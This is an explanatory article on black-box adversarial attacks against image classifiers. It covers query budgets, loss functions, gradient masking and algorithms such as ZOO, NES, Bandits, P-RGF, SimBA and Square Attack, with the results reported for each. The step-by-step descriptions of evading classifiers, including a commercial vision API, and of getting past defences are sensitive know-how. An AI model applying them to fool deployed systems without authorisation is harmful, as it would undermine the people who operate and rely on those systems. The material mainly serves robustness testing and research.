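# Random-walk and weighted-sampling search in black-box adversarial attacks, and how query efficiency is measured

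## What a black-box attack is and what counts as a query

A black-box adversarial attack searches for a small change to an input that makes a machine-learning classifier err, using only the classifier's outputs. The attacker cannot see the model's parameters or its gradients (the derivatives that measure how much each score would change if one input number changed slightly). Sending one input and receiving the classifier's output counts as one query. Nearly all of the research concerns image classifiers. In *SoK*, Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) surveyed 164 black-box attacks on them, published from 2014 to 2023.

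Many black-box attacks are designed to need fewer queries than earlier ones. Some of the strongest simply take a random step, check whether it helped, and keep it if it did. Weighted sampling makes the kinds of step that worked before more likely to be tried again.

### The task

A classifier $f$ takes an image $x$ of $d$ numbers, each between 0 and 1, and returns a score $f_k(x)$ for each of $K$ classes. Its prediction is the class with the highest score. Let $y$ be the correct class, and suppose the classifier gets it right (evaluations normally skip images that it already gets wrong). Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, define an adversarial example as a point $\hat{x}$ with

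$$\arg\max_k f_k(\hat{x}) \neq y, \qquad \|\hat{x}-x\|_p \le \varepsilon, \qquad \hat{x}\in[0,1]^d .$$

The last condition keeps $\hat{x}$ a valid image, and the middle one is the perturbation bound. The two most common norms for this bound are l∞, the largest change to any single number, and l2, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. A value of ε means little without its norm, because the two norms permit quite different changes. An l∞ bound of 8 on the 0–255 brightness scale, about 0.031 in the units of $x$, lets the attacker shift every number by that much at once. On a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels, that adds up to an l2 norm of about 12. *Prior Convictions* (Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry, 2018) gives 4.0 as a typical l2 bound. Spread evenly over the same image, a change of that size moves each number by less than three brightness levels, but the attacker could instead use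 all of it to change sixteen numbers from 0 to 1.

An untargeted attack succeeds if the model predicts any wrong class, while a targeted attack must make it predict one particular class $t$, which is strictly harder. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, prefer targeted attacks on ImageNet, a large photograph collection with many near-identical classes, because mistaking a German shepherd for a Doberman may not mean much. Someone defending a model would instead prefer to test against untargeted attacks, because resisting them is the stronger claim.

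To search for $\hat{x}$ the attacker needs a number that shrinks as the classifier gets closer to erring. The usual choice is the margin loss, the true class's score minus the highest other score:

$$L(\hat{x}) = f_y(\hat{x}) - \max_{k\neq y} f_k(\hat{x}).$$

The attack minimises $L$ inside the bound and has succeeded once $L$ falls below zero. For a targeted attack the loss becomes $\max_{k\neq t} f_k(\hat{x}) - f_t(\hat{x})$. Here is an invented run on a picture of a cat, with three classes:

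| Query | Cat | Dog | Fox | Margin loss | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original image | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.30 | starting point |
| Proposal 1 | 0.52 | 0.38 | 0.10 | 0.14 | accept |
| Proposal 2 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.20 | reject |
| Proposal 3 | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.09 | −0.03 | success |

In the first step, the cat score drops by 0.08 and the dog score rises by the same amount, so the margin falls from 0.30 to 0.14 and the attacker keeps the change. Proposal 2 lowers the cat score further, but the dog score drops more, so the margin rises and the attacker rejects the change. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) describes the acceptance rule as depending only on the true class's score, and under that rule the attacker would have kept proposal 2. A targeted attack aimed at "fox" would also have kept it, because the loss for that attack falls from 0.42 to 0.30.

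Papers define the loss in slightly different ways. *BlackboxBench* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2023) clips it at zero, so its attacks stop when the loss reaches zero instead of when it falls below zero. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) computes the margin from logits, the raw outputs that a network later converts to probabilities, because logits respond more linearly to changes in the image. The conversion keeps the classes in the same order, so the margin has the same sign whether it is computed from logits or probabilities, but the choice can change which of two failed proposals scores better.

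### What the reply contains

The attacker's access determines how much of that table it sees. A score-based attack reads every column. A decision-based attack reads only the winning label, so it would have received "cat", "cat", "cat", "dog", with no hint that the first proposal had helped. Such attacks usually reverse the problem and, in Zheng and colleagues' formulation, minimise the distance to $x$ while keeping the image misclassified. The search starts from an image that the classifier already gets wrong, possibly one far from $x$, and moves it towards $x$.

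Top-$k$ access lies in between, since the attacker sees scores for only the $k$ highest-scoring classes. With $k=1$, the attacker in the example would see the cat score fall from 0.60 to 0.52 but could not compute the margin.

Researchers disagree about which kind of access is most realistic. *Low Rank Adaptation for Adversarial Perturbation* (2026) treats decision-based access as the most practical assumption, on the grounds that most deployed applications return only a label. Suya and colleagues think top-k fits most commercial interfaces, and point to Google's Cloud Vision and to Clarifai, whose models return scores for at most 200 classes. Both can be right about different products (a face-matching tool may return only "match" or "no match"). Surprisingly little work exists on the top-k case, and Suya and colleagues found only one attack designed for it. They adapted a stronger score-based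 attack to top-1 scores and beat that earlier attack in targeted attacks of up to 100,000 queries, but their version still did worse than an attack that used only labels. An attacker with top-k access can always ignore the scores, so the result must reflect immature methods rather than useless scores.

*GSBA^K* (Reza, Jin and colleagues, 2025) also describes a "top-K" attack, but uses the term for the attacker's goal, which is to change all of the classifier's K highest predictions. In that attack, the attacker receives the full set of probabilities.

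### With or without a surrogate

Attackers also differ in whether they have a surrogate model, which they can access in full and use to guess how the target behaves. A pure transfer attack computes an adversarial example by following the surrogate's gradients, then submits it to the target, which it may not fool. The search itself needs no queries to the target. Hybrid attacks query the target during the search but also use the surrogate, for instance to find a good starting image or better directions to try.

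Query counts from attacks with and without surrogates should not be compared directly. Andriushchenko and colleagues object that the savings in queries don't account for the resources needed to train the surrogate, which are substantial for a dataset as large as ImageNet. If the attacker uses the target to label the surrogate's training images, those labels are queries too. Ilyas and colleagues judged this approach less query-efficient overall than estimating gradients directly, although its efficiency improves with the number of images attacked, because the attacker trains the surrogate only once. The main optimisers for random and weighted search use no surrogate in their basic form.

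### Why a tester with full access may still use one

Someone who owns the classifier can compute its gradients exactly, and an attack that follows them needs much less computation. Guo, Frank and Weinberger (2018), in *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation*, write that a gradient-based attack on an ImageNet model can need as few as 10 gradients, while the black-box attacks of the time needed 10,000 to 100,000 queries. The reason to run a black-box attack anyway is gradient masking, in which the gradients carry no useful information even though adversarial examples lie close to the input.

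A simple way to mask gradients is to round every pixel to a coarse grid before classifying. For almost all pixel values, a tiny change leaves the rounded value the same, so the derivative is zero and gives a gradient-based attack no direction to follow. A change large enough to reach the next grid value still alters the scores, and an attack that tries steps of finite size can detect this. Athalye and colleagues group deliberate gradient masking by cause. Some defences contain operations without a usable derivative, some add randomness that makes any single gradient misleading, and some chain so many computations together that the gradient vanishes or explodes. Seven of the nine defences they examined from one 2018 conference relied on one of these effects. Athalye and colleagues broke six of the seven completely and the other partly.

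Masking also arises by accident. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) traces zero gradients in classifiers of voting-ballot images to the limits of floating-point arithmetic. The models were so confident that their output probabilities were rounded to exactly 1 and 0. A score-based attack can have the same problem, because a margin computed from those rounded probabilities would also stay at exactly 1 whatever the attacker tried. A modified loss function fixed the problem in that case.

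An attacker with full access can do anything a black-box attacker can, so if a black-box attack does better than a gradient-based one, the gradient-based test is faulty. In 2018, Uesato and colleagues tested an ImageNet model that compressed each image as a JPEG before classifying it. Its accuracy was 15% on adversarial images built on the unprotected model but 0% against SPSA, an attack that estimates slopes from score differences and could therefore run on the whole pipeline. They also tested a model trained on adversarial examples, which had 47% accuracy against a gradient-based attack and 51% against SPSA. SPSA succeeded where the gradient-based attack failed on only 0.2% of images.

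Recent papers still compare black-box and gradient attacks to check for gradient masking. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) reports that SPSA was weaker than gradient descent on every model type tested except one, and infers masking only in that one. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) likewise treats the weakness of Square Attack, a random-search method, relative to three gradient-based attacks as a sign that gradients are not masked. A black-box attack that beats a gradient attack proves that the gradient attack missed something, but one that loses is much weaker evidence against masking, because it may just be a poor attack or have run out of queries. Andriushchenko and colleagues note that masking can also mislead attacks based on finite differences, such as SPSA, which is a reason to prefer random search, since it estimates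 no gradient.

### The size of the search space

A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has $d$ = 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers. If a blind search picks a direction uniformly at random, the squared cosine of its angle with the gradient averages $1/d$, so the typical cosine is about 1/388 in magnitude. Nearly every random step is therefore almost perpendicular to the direction that would help most.

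The usual response is to draw steps from a smaller family of patterns. Suppose the family has $d'$ dimensions and contains a share $c$ of the gradient's squared length. A random direction from it then has an average squared cosine of $c/d'$, which is greater than the full space's $1/d$ whenever $c > d'/d$. Reducing the number of dimensions by a factor of 64 therefore helps, to a first approximation, if the smaller space contains more than 1/64 of the gradient's squared length. Natural images seem to meet this condition easily.

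Tiling is the simpler of the two common families. The attacker divides the image into squares and gives all pixels in a square the same change within each colour channel. Tiles of side $k$ cut the dimension by a factor of $k^2$, so 8-pixel tiles leave 28 × 28 × 3 = 2,352 numbers. Ilyas and colleagues justify this by observing that neighbouring pixels tend to have similar gradients. They averaged the gradient over tiles on 5,000 ImageNet images and found that the result still pointed in much the same direction as the original, even for large tiles. By the condition above, tiles help once the cosine between the averaged and the true gradient exceeds $1/k$, which is 1/6 for the 6-pixel tiles in their attack. Tiles also suit the l∞ bound, because every tile can be set to exactly $+\varepsilon$ or $-\varepsilon$, and Andriushchenko and colleagues observe that successful l∞ perturbations usually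 lie at those values.

The other family consists of low-frequency cosine patterns. The discrete cosine transform rewrites an image as a sum of cosine waves of different frequencies. Guo and colleagues draw random coefficients for only the lowest frequencies, set the rest to zero, and transform back, which gives smooth blotches instead of pixel noise. They keep a fraction $r$ of the frequencies along each side of the image, so $r = 1/8$ again leaves 2,352 numbers. When they added random noise of a fixed size to 1,000 ImageNet images, noise with $r$ near 1/8 fooled the classifier most often and unrestricted noise least often.

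Guo and colleagues tested how far the search space can shrink before it no longer contains adversarial examples. They used a gradient-based attack so that the difficulty of searching would not affect the result. The attack succeeded on every image with all 150,528 numbers and with only 2,352, though the mean squared change was about two and a half times as large with 2,352. It succeeded on 95.5% of images with 588 numbers and on 56% with 147.

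*On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations* (2019) concludes that restricting perturbations to low frequencies is not more effective in general and mainly exploits weaknesses of the defended models of the time. Its evidence comes from attacks that compute gradients on the target or a surrogate. These attacks gain little from a smaller search space, so the result doesn't refute the query savings. It is still a reason not to assume that every classifier is weakest at low frequencies.

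### The loop that the optimisers share

With the loss and a family of patterns in place, a score-based attack runs as follows.

1. Start from $x$, or from $x$ plus some initial pattern inside the bound, and query it to get the loss.
2. Propose a change, add it to the current image, and clip the result to the bound and to valid pixel values.
3. Query the clipped image and compute its loss.
4. Accept the new image if its loss is lower than the best so far. Otherwise reject it and keep the old one.
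5. Stop with a success when the loss falls below zero, or with a failure when the query budget Q runs out. If neither has happened, return to step 2.

*Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) describes the accept-if-better rule as common among query-based attacks, and Zheng and colleagues fit 29 query-based attacks, including decision-based ones, into a similar scheme. The optimisers differ mostly in where the proposals in step 2 come from and whether past replies influence them. They also differ in step 4, where a decision-based attack accepts a proposal if the classifier still misclassifies it, and many gradient-estimating attacks accept every update without testing it.

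One pass through the loop can use more than one query. Square Attack uses one query per proposal, so its iteration count equals its query count. *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) notes that in other attacks, generating a single proposal may take several queries, and all of them count against Q. An attacker who measures the gradient one number at a time needs $d + 1$ queries for each estimate, or 150,529 for the image above, before taking a step.

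## Estimating the gradient by finite differences

A finite-difference attack queries the model on nearby images and estimates the gradient from the differences in their losses. It then follows this estimate as a gradient-based attack would follow the exact gradient.

The $d+1$ queries mentioned above pay for one-sided differences, which compare $L(x)$ with the loss after a change to one number. A symmetric difference queries both sides of $x$:

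$$\hat g_i = \frac{L(x+he_i)-L(x-he_i)}{2h},$$

where $e_i$ changes only the $i$-th number and $h$ is a small step. The curvature of the loss shifts both values by nearly the same amount and cancels in the subtraction, so the error shrinks with $h^2$ instead of $h$. A full gradient costs $2d$ queries, or 301,056 for a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels. At that price, an attack of 100 steps would need 30 million.

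### ZOO: a few coordinates at a time

*ZOO* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) saves queries by estimating only part of the gradient at each step. The attack picks 128 coordinates at random, measures the slope along each with two queries, and changes only those coordinates, so each update takes 256 queries. It sets the step sizes with Adam, a standard rule that uses running averages of past slopes. ZOO minimises the squared l2 norm of the perturbation plus a weighted loss, with no fixed bound on the perturbation's size.

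For ImageNet, Chen and colleagues also shrank the search space to 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers and enlarged the resulting perturbation to full size by interpolation. If progress stalls, the attack moves to a finer grid, where it picks more coordinates from regions where the perturbation has already changed most. This is an early form of weighted sampling.

In 2017, the version that searched over 3,072 numbers fooled an ImageNet classifier called Inception-v3 on 88.9% of 150 images. Each attack could run for up to 1,500 iterations, or 384,000 queries, fewer than the 536,406 needed to estimate one full gradient at that model's input size of 299 × 299. The perturbations had an average l2 norm of 1.20, compared with 0.37 for a gradient-based attack. Chen and colleagues also tried a deliberately hard targeted attack, making the model label an image of a bagel as a grand piano. This took 15,227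 iterations (about 3.9 million queries) with every technique in use and 17,403 without the weighted choice of coordinates. The attack failed without the gradual refinement of the grid. This test used only one image, so it is weak evidence of how much the weighting helps in general.

### NES: random directions instead of coordinates

A slope along one pixel reveals nothing about the other pixels. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, instead changed all of them at once in random directions. Their estimator comes from natural evolution strategies (NES). With $n$ directions $u_i$, whose entries are independent standard Gaussian numbers, it is

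$$\hat g = \frac{1}{2n\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[L(x+\sigma u_i)-L(x-\sigma u_i)\big]\,u_i ,$$

where σ sets the size of the step. One estimate costs $2n$ queries.

NES was designed to improve a distribution of candidates. It centres a Gaussian on the current point $x$ and estimates how the average loss over that distribution would change if the centre moved. The derivative of this average with respect to the centre is $\mathbb{E}[L(x+\sigma u)\,u]/\sigma$, which the attacker can approximate by sampling. Pairing each $u_i$ with $-u_i$ reduces the variance of the estimate and gives the formula above.

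The formula is also a finite-difference estimate. For small $\sigma$, each bracket divided by $2\sigma$ approximates the slope along $u_i$, which is $u_i^\top\nabla L$. The estimator multiplies each direction by its slope and averages the results. Since $\mathbb{E}[uu^\top]$ is the identity matrix, the average tends to $\nabla L$ as $n$ grows. The method carries no candidates over to a next generation. A direction that raises the loss is as useful as one that lowers it, because its slope has the opposite sign. SPSA works the same way but uses directions with entries of +1 or −1.

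The attacker then moves every pixel value by a fixed amount η against the sign of its estimated slope and clips the image to the bound. With σ = 0.001, η = 0.01 and 50 queries per estimate, targeted attacks on Inception-v3 succeeded on 99.2% of 1,000 images within an l∞ bound of 0.05. The median was 11,550 queries, or 231 steps. The NES paper claims an improvement of two to three orders of magnitude over earlier gradient estimation methods such as ZOO, but does not compare them directly, because ZOO minimises an l2 distance and runs for a fixed number of iterations.

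### How good the estimate is

Suppose that the $n$ directions are orthogonal, have length 1 and are otherwise random, and that the step is small enough to measure slopes exactly. Write $g$ for the true gradient. Up to a scale factor that doesn't affect its direction, the estimate is

$$\hat g=\sum_{i=1}^{n}(u_i^\top g)\,u_i ,$$

which is the projection of $g$ onto the space that the directions span. The product $\hat g^\top g$ therefore equals $\|\hat g\|^2$, and

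$$\cos^2(\hat g,g)=\frac{(\hat g^\top g)^2}{\|\hat g\|^2\|g\|^2}=\frac{\|\hat g\|^2}{\|g\|^2}=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{(u_i^\top g)^2}{\|g\|^2}.$$

If the attacker extended the $n$ directions to a complete set of $d$, the $d$ terms would add up to 1. By symmetry they all have the same expected value, so each averages $1/d$ and

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\cos^2(\hat g,g)\big]=\frac{n}{d}.$$

For $n=100$ and $d=150{,}528$, the typical cosine between the estimate and the gradient is about 0.03. In a space of 1,500 dimensions it rises to about 0.26 if the gradient lies entirely in that space. If the smaller space contains only part of the gradient, the typical squared cosine rises from $c/d'$ for one direction to $cn/d'$ for $n$ directions. With 8-pixel tiles ($d'=2{,}352$) that capture a quarter of the gradient's squared length ($c=0.25$), 100 directions give a cosine of about 0.10.

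Independent random directions are not exactly orthogonal, but the difference is negligible in this many dimensions. A theorem in *Improving Black-box Adversarial Attacks with a Transfer-based Prior* (Cheng, Dong and colleagues, 2019) implies a corresponding value of $n/(d+n-1)$ for independent unit-length directions, which is within 0.1% of $n/d$ here.

An attack can make progress with a poor gradient estimate, even one whose cosine with the true gradient is 0.03. In *Prior Convictions*, Ilyas and colleagues gave 20% of the gradient's signs their correct values and chose the rest at random. A single step of 0.05 using these signs fooled the classifier on more than 60% of 1,000 images. The signs were still far more accurate than any estimate from 100 directions in the full space, which is why NES needs many steps.

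Using more directions per estimate does not necessarily save queries. If the gradient changes at a rate of at most $M$, moving a distance $s$ against an estimate with cosine $\rho$ lowers the loss by at least $s\rho\|g\|-Ms^2/2$. The best choice is $s=\rho\|g\|/M$, which guarantees a decrease of $\rho^2\|g\|^2/(2M)$. Since $\rho^2$ averages $n/d$, doubling the number of directions doubles the guaranteed decrease on average, but also doubles the number of queries. *On the Convergence of Prior-Guided Zeroth-Order Optimization Algorithms* (2021) proves a bound with the same scaling for smooth convex losses, where the number of steps needed grows with $d/n$. Neural network losses are not convex, so this is only a guide, but it explains why very different settings can work. When Ilyas and colleagues tuned NES for *Prior Convictions*, they settled on 100 samples per step under the l∞ bound and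 10 under l2.

Ilyas and colleagues also argue that NES is close to optimal for an attacker who knows nothing about the gradient, because it nearly matches least squares, the standard best fit to the measured slopes. Their explicit bound is too loose to establish this. For 100 queries in 300,000 dimensions, it allows the two estimates' inner products with the gradient to differ by 1.25 times the gradient's squared length, but the difference can never exceed the squared length itself. A better reason to believe the claim is that random directions are nearly orthogonal. Large savings therefore have to come from prior knowledge of where the gradient points.

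### Bandits: remembering the last gradient

The attack in *Prior Convictions*, called Bandits, uses two such priors. The data prior is the local similarity that justifies its 6-pixel tiles. The time prior is that the gradient changes little from one step to the next. Along NES attacks on 1,000 ImageNet images, successive gradients had a cosine of about 0.9. NES discards its estimate after every step, while Bandits carries it over:

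1. Keep a vector $v$, the running guess at the gradient, with one entry for each tile and colour channel. In the l2 version it starts at zero.
2. Draw a random direction $u$ and form two guesses, $v+\delta u$ and $v-\delta u$.
3. Enlarge both guesses to the size of the image, move the image a short distance ζ along each, and query the two results.
4. Add to $v$ the direction $u$, multiplied by a learning rate and by the difference between the two losses divided by $\delta\zeta$.
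5. Move the image one step against $v$, clip it to the bound, and return to step 2 without resetting $v$.

For small steps, the scaled difference in step 4 is about twice the slope along $u$. Each pass therefore adds roughly what one pair of queries adds to an NES estimate, but the image moves after two queries instead of dozens. If the attacker also checks the new image itself, that takes one more query. The l∞ version keeps the entries of $v$ between −1 and 1 and uses a multiplicative update.

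Ilyas and colleagues tested the attack on Inception-v3 with 10,000 images and a budget of 10,000 queries. The first two query columns are means over the images on which NES succeeded, so they cover the same images for all three attacks.

| Attack | Queries, l∞ | Queries, l2 | Failures, l∞ | Failures, l2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 1,735 | 2,938 | 22.2% | 34.4% |
| Bandits, time prior only | 1,214 | 2,421 | 11.6% | 30.4% |
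| Bandits, both priors | 703 | 999 | 4.6% | 15.5% |

The time prior cut queries by 30% under l∞ and 18% under l2. Adding tiling cut the remaining queries by 42% and 59%, respectively. Tiling therefore contributed more than the time prior, and it doesn't require a bandit method.

### P-RGF: asking a surrogate for a hint

Cheng and colleagues get their prior from a surrogate model. They start from a random gradient-free estimator (RGF), which is close to NES but uses one-sided differences, so $n$ directions cost $n+1$ queries. Their version, prior-guided RGF or P-RGF, tilts the random directions towards the surrogate's gradient:

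1. Compute the surrogate's gradient at the current image and scale it to length 1. Call it $v$. This needs no queries to the target.
2. Estimate the cosine α between $v$ and the target's gradient. One difference along $v$ gives $v^\top g$. The length of $g$ comes from the slopes along 10 random directions, because a squared slope averages $\|g\|^2/d$. The attack repeats this length measurement only every 10 iterations.
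3. Calculate a weight λ between 0 and 1 from α, $n$ and $d$. A closer match or a smaller $n$ calls for a larger weight.
4. If λ = 1, use $v$ as the estimate and skip the remaining queries. Otherwise draw directions $u_i=\sqrt{\lambda}\,v+\sqrt{1-\lambda}\,r_i$, where $r_i$ is a random direction of length 1 perpendicular to $v$.
5. Measure the slopes along the $u_i$, combine them as in RGF, and move the image.

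Even a weak surrogate can be useful. P-RGF uses the surrogate alone once $\alpha^2\ge(2n-1)/(d+2n-2)$, a threshold roughly equal to the squared cosine that twice as many random directions would achieve. For 50 directions and an input of 150,528 numbers, the threshold is a cosine of 0.026. The surrogate helps most at the beginning, and its average weight falls as the attack goes on.

Cheng and colleagues attacked three classifiers under an l2 bound, with ResNet-152 as the surrogate, 1,000 images and a budget of 10,000 queries. These are the mean queries on successes:

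| Target | RGF | P-RGF | RGF with tiles | P-RGF with tiles | Bandits, both priors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 1,309 | 745 | 910 | 649 | 874 |
| VGG-16 | 749 | 331 | 372 | 250 | 278 |
| ResNet-50 | 673 | 265 | 429 | 232 | 512 |

The RGF and P-RGF attacks succeeded on at least 97.7% of images and Bandits on 94.9% to 97.2%. Without tiles, the surrogate saved 61% of queries on ResNet-50, which has the same basic design as the surrogate, and 43% on Inception-v3. With tiles it saved 46% and 29%, so the two priors provide some of the same information. With tiles and λ fixed at 0.5, which gives the surrogate too much weight, the attack on Inception-v3 needed 1,047 queries, more than with no surrogate. None of these counts includes the computation needed to train the surrogate.

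RGF with tiles discards its estimate after each step, yet it beat Bandits on ResNet-50 and nearly matched it on Inception-v3, with a higher success rate on both. This is further evidence that most of Bandits' advantage over NES came from the tiles.

### When to use it and how it fails

Gradient estimation works well when the target returns precise, repeatable scores that change smoothly with the input. It is especially attractive to an attacker who already has a reasonable surrogate model. The queries for one NES estimate don't depend on each other, so the attacker can send them all at once. Bandits doesn't allow this because each pair of queries depends on the result of the previous pair. Some decision-based attacks estimate gradients from labels alone, but the methods in this section need scores.

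The most common cause of a worthless estimate is too small a step. ZOO uses $h=0.0001$, about a fortieth of one brightness level in an 8-bit image. If the target accepts only 8-bit files, both queries round to the same image and every estimated slope is zero. Rounding the scores can also hide a small difference between them.

Noise has the opposite effect, producing large but meaningless slopes. If each loss carries independent noise with standard deviation $s$, the symmetric difference has noise with standard deviation $s/(\sqrt2\,h)$. With $s=0.001$ and ZOO's step, that is about 7, far more than the slope for almost any single pixel. A step ten times larger cuts the noise tenfold without extra queries, whereas averaging would require repeating each query 100 times. In *Thwarting finite difference adversarial attacks with output randomization*, Khan, Khan and colleagues (2019) use this effect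 as a defence by adding noise to the scores.

An attacker can check the estimate with a few queries by measuring the slope along one direction at several step sizes. A reliable estimate stays roughly constant over a range of step sizes. If the estimate is exactly zero until the step size $h$ reaches some threshold, rounding is the likely cause. If it grows in proportion to $1/h$ as $h$ shrinks, the attacker is measuring noise.

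The learning rate is harder to diagnose. *Parsimonious Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Efficient Combinatorial Optimization* (Moon, An and Song, 2019) criticises gradient-estimating attacks for their sensitivity to the learning rate, decay rates and update rule, and partly for that reason proposes a search that does not estimate the gradient. Gradient-estimating attacks usually accept every update, so the loss jumps up and down if the learning rate is too high, and falls steadily until the query budget runs out if it is too low. The right setting can also vary widely between tasks. Ilyas and colleagues set the learning rate for Bandits' running guess to 100 under l∞ and 0.1 under l2. When they reused their Inception-v3 settings on VGG-16, Bandits failed on 17.2% of images under the l2 bound, compared with 11.6% for NES.

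The estimate can fail when gradients are masked, even if the step and the learning rate are sensible. Chen and colleagues found it essential to take logarithms of the scores when attacking very confident classifiers. This magnifies changes in small scores but cannot recover scores already rounded to zero. The attacker can also cause the problem. On the MNIST handwritten digits, ZOO used a change of variables to keep pixels between 0 and 1, but this made the estimated slopes vanish near those values, so Chen and colleagues clipped the pixels instead.

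Defences that compress or randomise the input can cause similar trouble. In Cheng and colleagues' tests, NES succeeded on 95.5% of images against plain Inception-v3, 47.3% against JPEG compression, and 23.2% against random transformations. RGF fell to 41.5% and 19.5% against the same two defences, but with tiles it recovered to 70.4% and 54.9%. SPSA succeeded on only 40.0% of images against JPEG compression, although Uesato and colleagues had used it to reduce a JPEG-protected model to zero accuracy. A low success rate from one of these attacks may therefore reflect its settings or budget, and a tester should try larger steps and smoother patterns before concluding that the defence works.

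## Random search

Random search draws each step at random, instead of using a gradient estimate to choose it, and keeps the step only if the loss falls. Rastrigin introduced the method in 1963. Each step starts from the best image so far, so the method differs from trying unrelated random images inside the bound.

Random search follows the slope of the loss on average, without the attacker having to measure it. If the loss is nearly linear over the length of a step and all directions are equally likely, half of the steps lower the loss, and the average direction of those steps is exactly opposite to the gradient. Random search gets less information from each query than NES does, because it discards a step that raises the loss, whereas NES would reverse it.

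Only the order of the two losses matters, so any transformation that preserves it, such as doubling every loss, would leave the search unchanged. Random search also doesn't use tiny probing steps, whose effect on the scores could be lost in rounding. It can still get stuck if the scores are so coarse that every proposal ties with the current image. If the scores are noisy, an image can get a low loss by luck, and the attacker then rejects real improvements that don't beat it. Querying the current image again from time to time would correct this but require extra queries.

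The main design choice is the distribution from which steps are sampled. SimBA and Square Attack fix it in advance, while some later attacks learn it from past successes.

### SimBA: one direction at a time

Guo, Gardner and colleagues (2019), in *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, introduced SimBA, which fits in about 20 lines of code. It takes its steps from a set of orthonormal directions, meaning that each has length 1 and is perpendicular to all the others. The attack minimises the true class's score instead of the margin:

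1. Draw a direction $q$ at random from those not yet used.
2. Query the current image plus $\eta q$, where η is the step size. If the true class's score falls, keep the change and return to step 1.
3. Otherwise query the current image minus $\eta q$, and keep that change if the score falls.
4. If neither change helps, discard $q$. Return to step 1.

A direction costs one query if the plus trial works and two if it doesn't. The average was 1.4 to 1.5.

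The orthonormal directions also limit the size of the perturbation. After $T$ directions the total change is $\delta_T=\sum_t \alpha_t q_t$, where each $\alpha_t$ is η, −η or 0. The products between different directions vanish, so

$$\|\delta_T\|_2^2=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\alpha_t^2\le T\eta^2, \qquad \|\delta_T\|_2\le\sqrt{T}\,\eta .$$

With the paper's step size of 0.2, an l2 bound of 5 allows up to 625 accepted steps. Halving the step size would allow four times as many.

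Guo and colleagues tried two sets of directions. Each direction in the first set changes one colour channel of one pixel. The second set consists of low-frequency cosine patterns, starting with the lowest eighth of the frequencies and adding more if those run out. In a test on one ImageNet photograph with a ResNet-50 classifier, either adding or subtracting the direction lowered the true class's score for 98% of the cosine directions, compared with 73% of the pixel directions.

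The full attack on 1,000 images could try up to 10,000 directions per image. Pixel steps succeeded on 98.6% of images, with a mean of 1,665 queries and a median of 944. Cosine steps succeeded on 97.8%, with a mean of 1,283 and a median of 582. In targeted attacks, cosine steps had the lower median (4,854 against 7,038) but the higher mean (8,824 against 7,899), and they failed on 3.5% of images while pixel steps failed on none. Low frequencies speed up the search on most images but may contain no adversarial example for a few. They gave no advantage on the small images of CIFAR-10, where the two versions needed 353 and 322 queries.

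SimBA also worked on Google Cloud Vision, a commercial service that returned scores for only its top labels. The attack therefore minimised the highest score among an image's three original top labels, to remove all three from the results. It succeeded on about 70% of 50 images within 5,000 queries.

SimBA's main weakness is that it cannot undo a step. Every new direction is perpendicular to the earlier ones, so a poor early choice permanently adds to the perturbation's norm. The basic algorithm doesn't enforce a bound on the norm, but a tester can apply one by counting only successes whose final perturbation is within it. When Andriushchenko and colleagues did this with an l2 bound of 5 and 10,000 queries, the cosine version failed on 12.7% of images against ResNet-50 and 35.5% against Inception-v3. Its success rate stopped rising once the perturbations had reached the bound.

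Changing one pixel at a time also takes many queries. To use fewer, the image-privacy method in *DP-TRAE* (2025) changes blocks of neighbouring pixels together. Like SimBA, it keeps a change only if it improves the result.

### Square Attack: large steps inside the bound

Square Attack uses the whole perturbation bound from its first query. Under l∞, it starts by adding vertical stripes one pixel wide to the image. Each stripe gets a random colour, made by shifting each of the three colour channels by $+\varepsilon$ or $-\varepsilon$. The attack then repeats these steps:

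1. Choose a random position for a square of side $h$.
2. For each colour channel, draw either $+2\varepsilon$ or $-2\varepsilon$ and add it to every pixel in the square.
3. Clip the result to the bound and to valid pixel values.
4. Query the image, and keep the square if the margin loss falls.

Here is a hypothetical update to the red channel of a 2 × 2 square, with ε = 0.05 and a draw of $+2\varepsilon$. The stripes have raised the left column and lowered the right.

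| Pixel | Original | Current | After adding 0.10 | After clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Top right | 0.42 | 0.37 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| Bottom left | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.53 | 0.43 |
| Bottom right | 0.98 | 0.93 | 1.03 | 1.00 |

Every pixel ends up at its original value plus ε, except the last, which stops at the maximum brightness of 1. Adding 2ε and clipping therefore replaces any earlier perturbation in the square with +ε, up to the brightness limit. If the margin falls, for example from 0.30 to 0.26, the attacker keeps the whole square. If the margin rises, all four pixels return to their previous values. A later square can overwrite this one, so Square Attack can correct an early mistake.

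The squares shrink on a fixed schedule, so the attack makes quick progress with large squares and then refines the result with smaller ones. The first squares each cover 5% of the image, and with a budget of 10,000 queries the attack halves this area after 10, 50, 200, 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000 iterations. On a 224 × 224 image, the side falls from 50 pixels to 35, 25, 18, 13, 9, 6, 4 and 3.

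The schedule scales with the query budget Q, so a run with Q = 1,000 reaches small squares much sooner than a run with Q = 10,000. A tester who wants to know how the attack performs with 1,000 queries should therefore run it with that budget rather than use the first 1,000 queries of a longer run.

In the l2 version, all pixels share a single limit, ε, on the perturbation's norm. The attack picks two random windows, removes the perturbation from one, and uses the freed norm to strengthen the other with a pattern that has two peaks of opposite sign. This keeps the perturbation's norm at ε before the attack clips the image to valid pixel values.

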